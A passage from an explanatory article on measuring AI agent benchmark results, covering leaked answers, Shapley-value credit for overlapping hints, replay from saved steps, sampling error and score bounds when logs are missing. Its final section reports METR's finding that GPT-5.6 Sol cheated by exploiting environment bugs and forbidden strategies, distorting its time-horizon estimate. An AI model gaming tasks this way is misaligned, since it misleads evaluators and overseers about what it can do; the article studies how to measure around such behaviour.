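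These results come from three open models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and the researchers planted every answer. AcquaBench therefore doesn't show how often agents find leaks in real evaluations, or how a frontier model would treat a suspicious sentence. The 135 questions also skew towards short answers, with an average of about 2.5 words, compared with 8.2 for answers to the rejected questions. A software repair is much longer than a name, and an agent may have to adapt it before it works.

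Another of Luo and Peng's tests shows how a rerun can go wrong. They planted the correct answer in a different form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", while the scorer still compared the agent's answer with the original wording. The larger Qwen model scored 10.5 points lower than in the clean version. It is more likely that the model copied a form the scorer rejected than that correct information made it so much worse at the questions.

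### Two sources that overlap

Several sources available to an agent during a run may contain the same help. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 100 tasks, some of which have a hint in the prompt and an answer on the web. The evaluator repeats the tasks under all four combinations of hint or no hint and web access or no web access.

| Prompt hint | Web answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | 70 |
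| Removed | Available | 68 |
| Available | Removed | 66 |
| Removed | Removed | 50 |

Removing only the hint lowers the score by 2 points, removing only the web answer lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 20. An evaluator who ran only the first two tests might conclude that the two sources together account for just 6 points.

If neither source ever hurts, no task needs both, and results don't vary by chance, then the agent solves 50 tasks unaided, 2 only with the hint, 4 only with the web answer, and 14 with either one alone. Removing a single source has no effect on those 14 tasks because the other is still there.

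One way to divide the 20 points is to add the sources one at a time, in both possible orders, and average what each contributes:

hint = [(66 − 50) + (70 − 68)] / 2 = (16 + 2) / 2 = 9

web answer = [(68 − 50) + (70 − 66)] / 2 = (18 + 4) / 2 = 11

This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for sharing the proceeds of joint work. The two shares always add up to the full 20. In this example, each source gets credit for the tasks that only it makes solvable, plus half of the 14 that either one alone makes solvable, so the hint gets 2 + 7 = 9 and the web answer gets 4 + 7 = 11.

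Deleting the hint would lower the score by 2 points with the web answer available and by 16 without it, so the hint's 9 points don't predict the effect of deleting it. They also don't correspond to nine particular passes that the hint produced. Splitting the 14 shared tasks equally is a convention, and other conventions are defensible. Since the agent reads the prompt before it searches, someone could credit the hint with all 14, which would give it 16 points and the web answer 4. The evaluator can estimate the agent's unaided score, which is 50, without choosing a convention.

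One source's effect can also depend on another. If the hint and the web page each held half of an answer, like the passages about the film, the score might be 70 with both and 50 otherwise. Removing either one would lower the score by 20 points, and adding the two effects would give 40, twice their combined effect. Averaging over both orders of removal gives each source 10.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same method to divide responsibility for a failure among an agent's steps. Shah tested it on an invented system in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about zero to a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, very close to the correct 0.91.

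The number of combinations to test doubles with each added source. Two sources need four combinations, while five, such as the prompt, files, the web, saved notes and a person, need 32. Shah samples orders at random instead of trying every one. An evaluator could also start by removing all the sources at once, then each one separately. If the separate effects add up to roughly the total effect, the other combinations may not be worth testing.

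### Replaying from a saved step

The evaluator doesn't always have to repeat the whole run. Shah's software restores everything the model had received before a given step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue from there. The change can be a different action, a different tool result, an edited conversation or another model. The software can also just ask the same model to decide again.

To test the engineer's hint, the evaluator could restore the hotel run at step 20 and continue it 20 times with the hint and 20 times without it. If the agent passed 18 times with the hint and 7 times without it, the hint would have a large effect, at least on an agent that had already spent 20 steps on the invoice template. Runs from the beginning might show a smaller effect, because in some of them the agent would never open the template.

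To measure the effect of her hint, the evaluator has to remove it from the conversation. If the model decided again at step 21 with the hint still there, the agent would probably open the same function every time.

Even then, the interruption itself might have helped more than its content, because any message could prompt the agent to reconsider. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest, among other comparisons, a replacement text of the same length with no useful content. In the hotel run, this could be "It might be worth knowing that there is plenty of time left today." It would serve the same purpose as the wrong answer in AcquaBench.

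The evaluator also has to consider what else the source changed. If the engineer had also corrected a file, deleting only her message would leave the correction in the workspace. The replay would have to start before she did either.

Shah also warns that redoing an early decision means redoing every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem decisive. He therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome by more than chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule for failed runs. It has a model write several corrections for a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if any correction leads to success. The more corrections it tries, the more likely one is to succeed by luck, so this rule is better for finding a possible repair than for measuring a step's influence.

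### Checking that the replay matches the original

A replay is useful only if the restored environment behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether it does on 24 saved states from an agent benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed program instead of a model, so that model behavior couldn't cause any differences.

The saved files were identical, and five copies restored from each state behaved identically. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot hadn't saved the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. The restored copies all started from the same wrong position, so comparing them only with one another would have missed the fault. Once the researchers saved and restored the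 position, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

The final grade didn't change in any of the 24 states, because the fixed program tried again when a tool failed. A language model might have reacted differently, but the experiment didn't test that. The practical lesson is to compare an unedited replay with the original run before editing anything. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the replay methods they reviewed comes with a measured rate of agreement between the two. They also point out that Shah has validated his method only on two invented systems, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

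Some runs are impossible to restore. A live website may have changed since the original run, and nobody can take back a sent email. Shah's method uses simulated tools instead of real ones that have lasting effects.

### Allowing for chance

Replaying the environment exactly doesn't make a commercial model repeat its output. Evaluators can often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Shah notes that hosted models vary even then, because of tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing. He adds that some current models may not accept a temperature setting at all. He found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed did repeat its output exactly.

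A single rerun of a commercial model is therefore weak evidence. If the hotel agent passes 9 out of 10 runs with the hint and 6 out of 10 without, the gap is 30 points, but its standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.18.

The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 66 points, so the hint might have had no effect. With 100 runs of each kind and the same pass rates, the interval would be about 19 to 41 points. For pass rates near 50%, the evaluator needs roughly 800 independent runs in each condition before an observed gap of only 5 points is clearly different from zero. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

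The evaluator should also rerun the unaltered version, rather than only comparing the altered runs with the original pass. Otherwise, if the agent first passed by luck, a failure on the rerun could be mistaken for the effect of removing the hint. Anthropic's BrowseComp correction has the same weakness.

### Score bounds when evidence is missing

Reruns are sometimes too expensive, or the company has withdrawn the model. The evaluator may then have to work from an incomplete record. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. The records show that 52 passes used no shortcut and that 6 depended on a leaked answer, but the network logs for the other 12 are lost. The evaluator can report a range for the score without leaks:

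lower bound = supported passes / all runs = 52 / 100 = 52%

upper bound = (supported passes + undecided passes) / all runs = (52 + 12) / 100 = 64%

The lower bound assumes that all 12 undecided passes depended on a leak, and the upper bound assumes that none did. Both count the six leaked passes as failures, although a rerun might show that the agent could have passed some of those tasks without help.

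Testing more tasks would narrow a confidence interval, but this range would stay about 12 points wide if the same share of logs went missing. Only better evidence can narrow the range. If a second agent had a range of 60% to 66%, the two ranges would overlap, so nobody could tell from these records which agent was better.

*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (Gao and Zhou, May 2026) proposes adding bounds like these to existing benchmarks. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research papers, describes the proposal as an extra reporting layer that shows how uncertain a score is. *AgentEval* (2026), a framework for testing agents that change their environment, also combines bounds with three-valued labels (pass, fail or unknown).

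Other evaluators prefer a single number. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instructs its AI judge to give no credit for a criterion it can't verify, and to record that evidence was missing. For the 100 tasks above, this would give a score of 52%, with 12 cases flagged. The rule is sensible for deciding whether to trust an agent with risky work, but the score is biased downwards as an estimate of ability, and it penalises an agent for logs that the evaluator lost.

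A judge that guesses when evidence is missing creates a worse problem, because readers can't see that the verdict is uncertain. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two AI judges reviewed runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's. It also roughly halved the cases in which either judge noticed that the benchmark had failed correct work.

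### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result changed enormously depending on how it counted runs with shortcuts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this horizon as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run.

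METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
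| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

Counting the cheating runs as failures probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved all of them. The two figures resemble the bounds for missing evidence, although METR may have missed some cheating, and each figure has sampling error.

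Leaving out the runs where the model cheated works well only if it would otherwise have done about as well on them as on the remaining runs of similar length. If the model cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, excluding those runs removes many of its likely failures and makes the horizon too long. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

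METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced a different set of disputed runs.

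METR could use a controlled rerun to replace the choice of counting rule with a measurement. It would repair the tasks the model cheated on, then run them again several times, along with some of the tasks the model did not cheat on. If the model still solved most of the repaired tasks, 11.3 hours would be too low. If it failed nearly all of them, the standard method would have been about right for this model.
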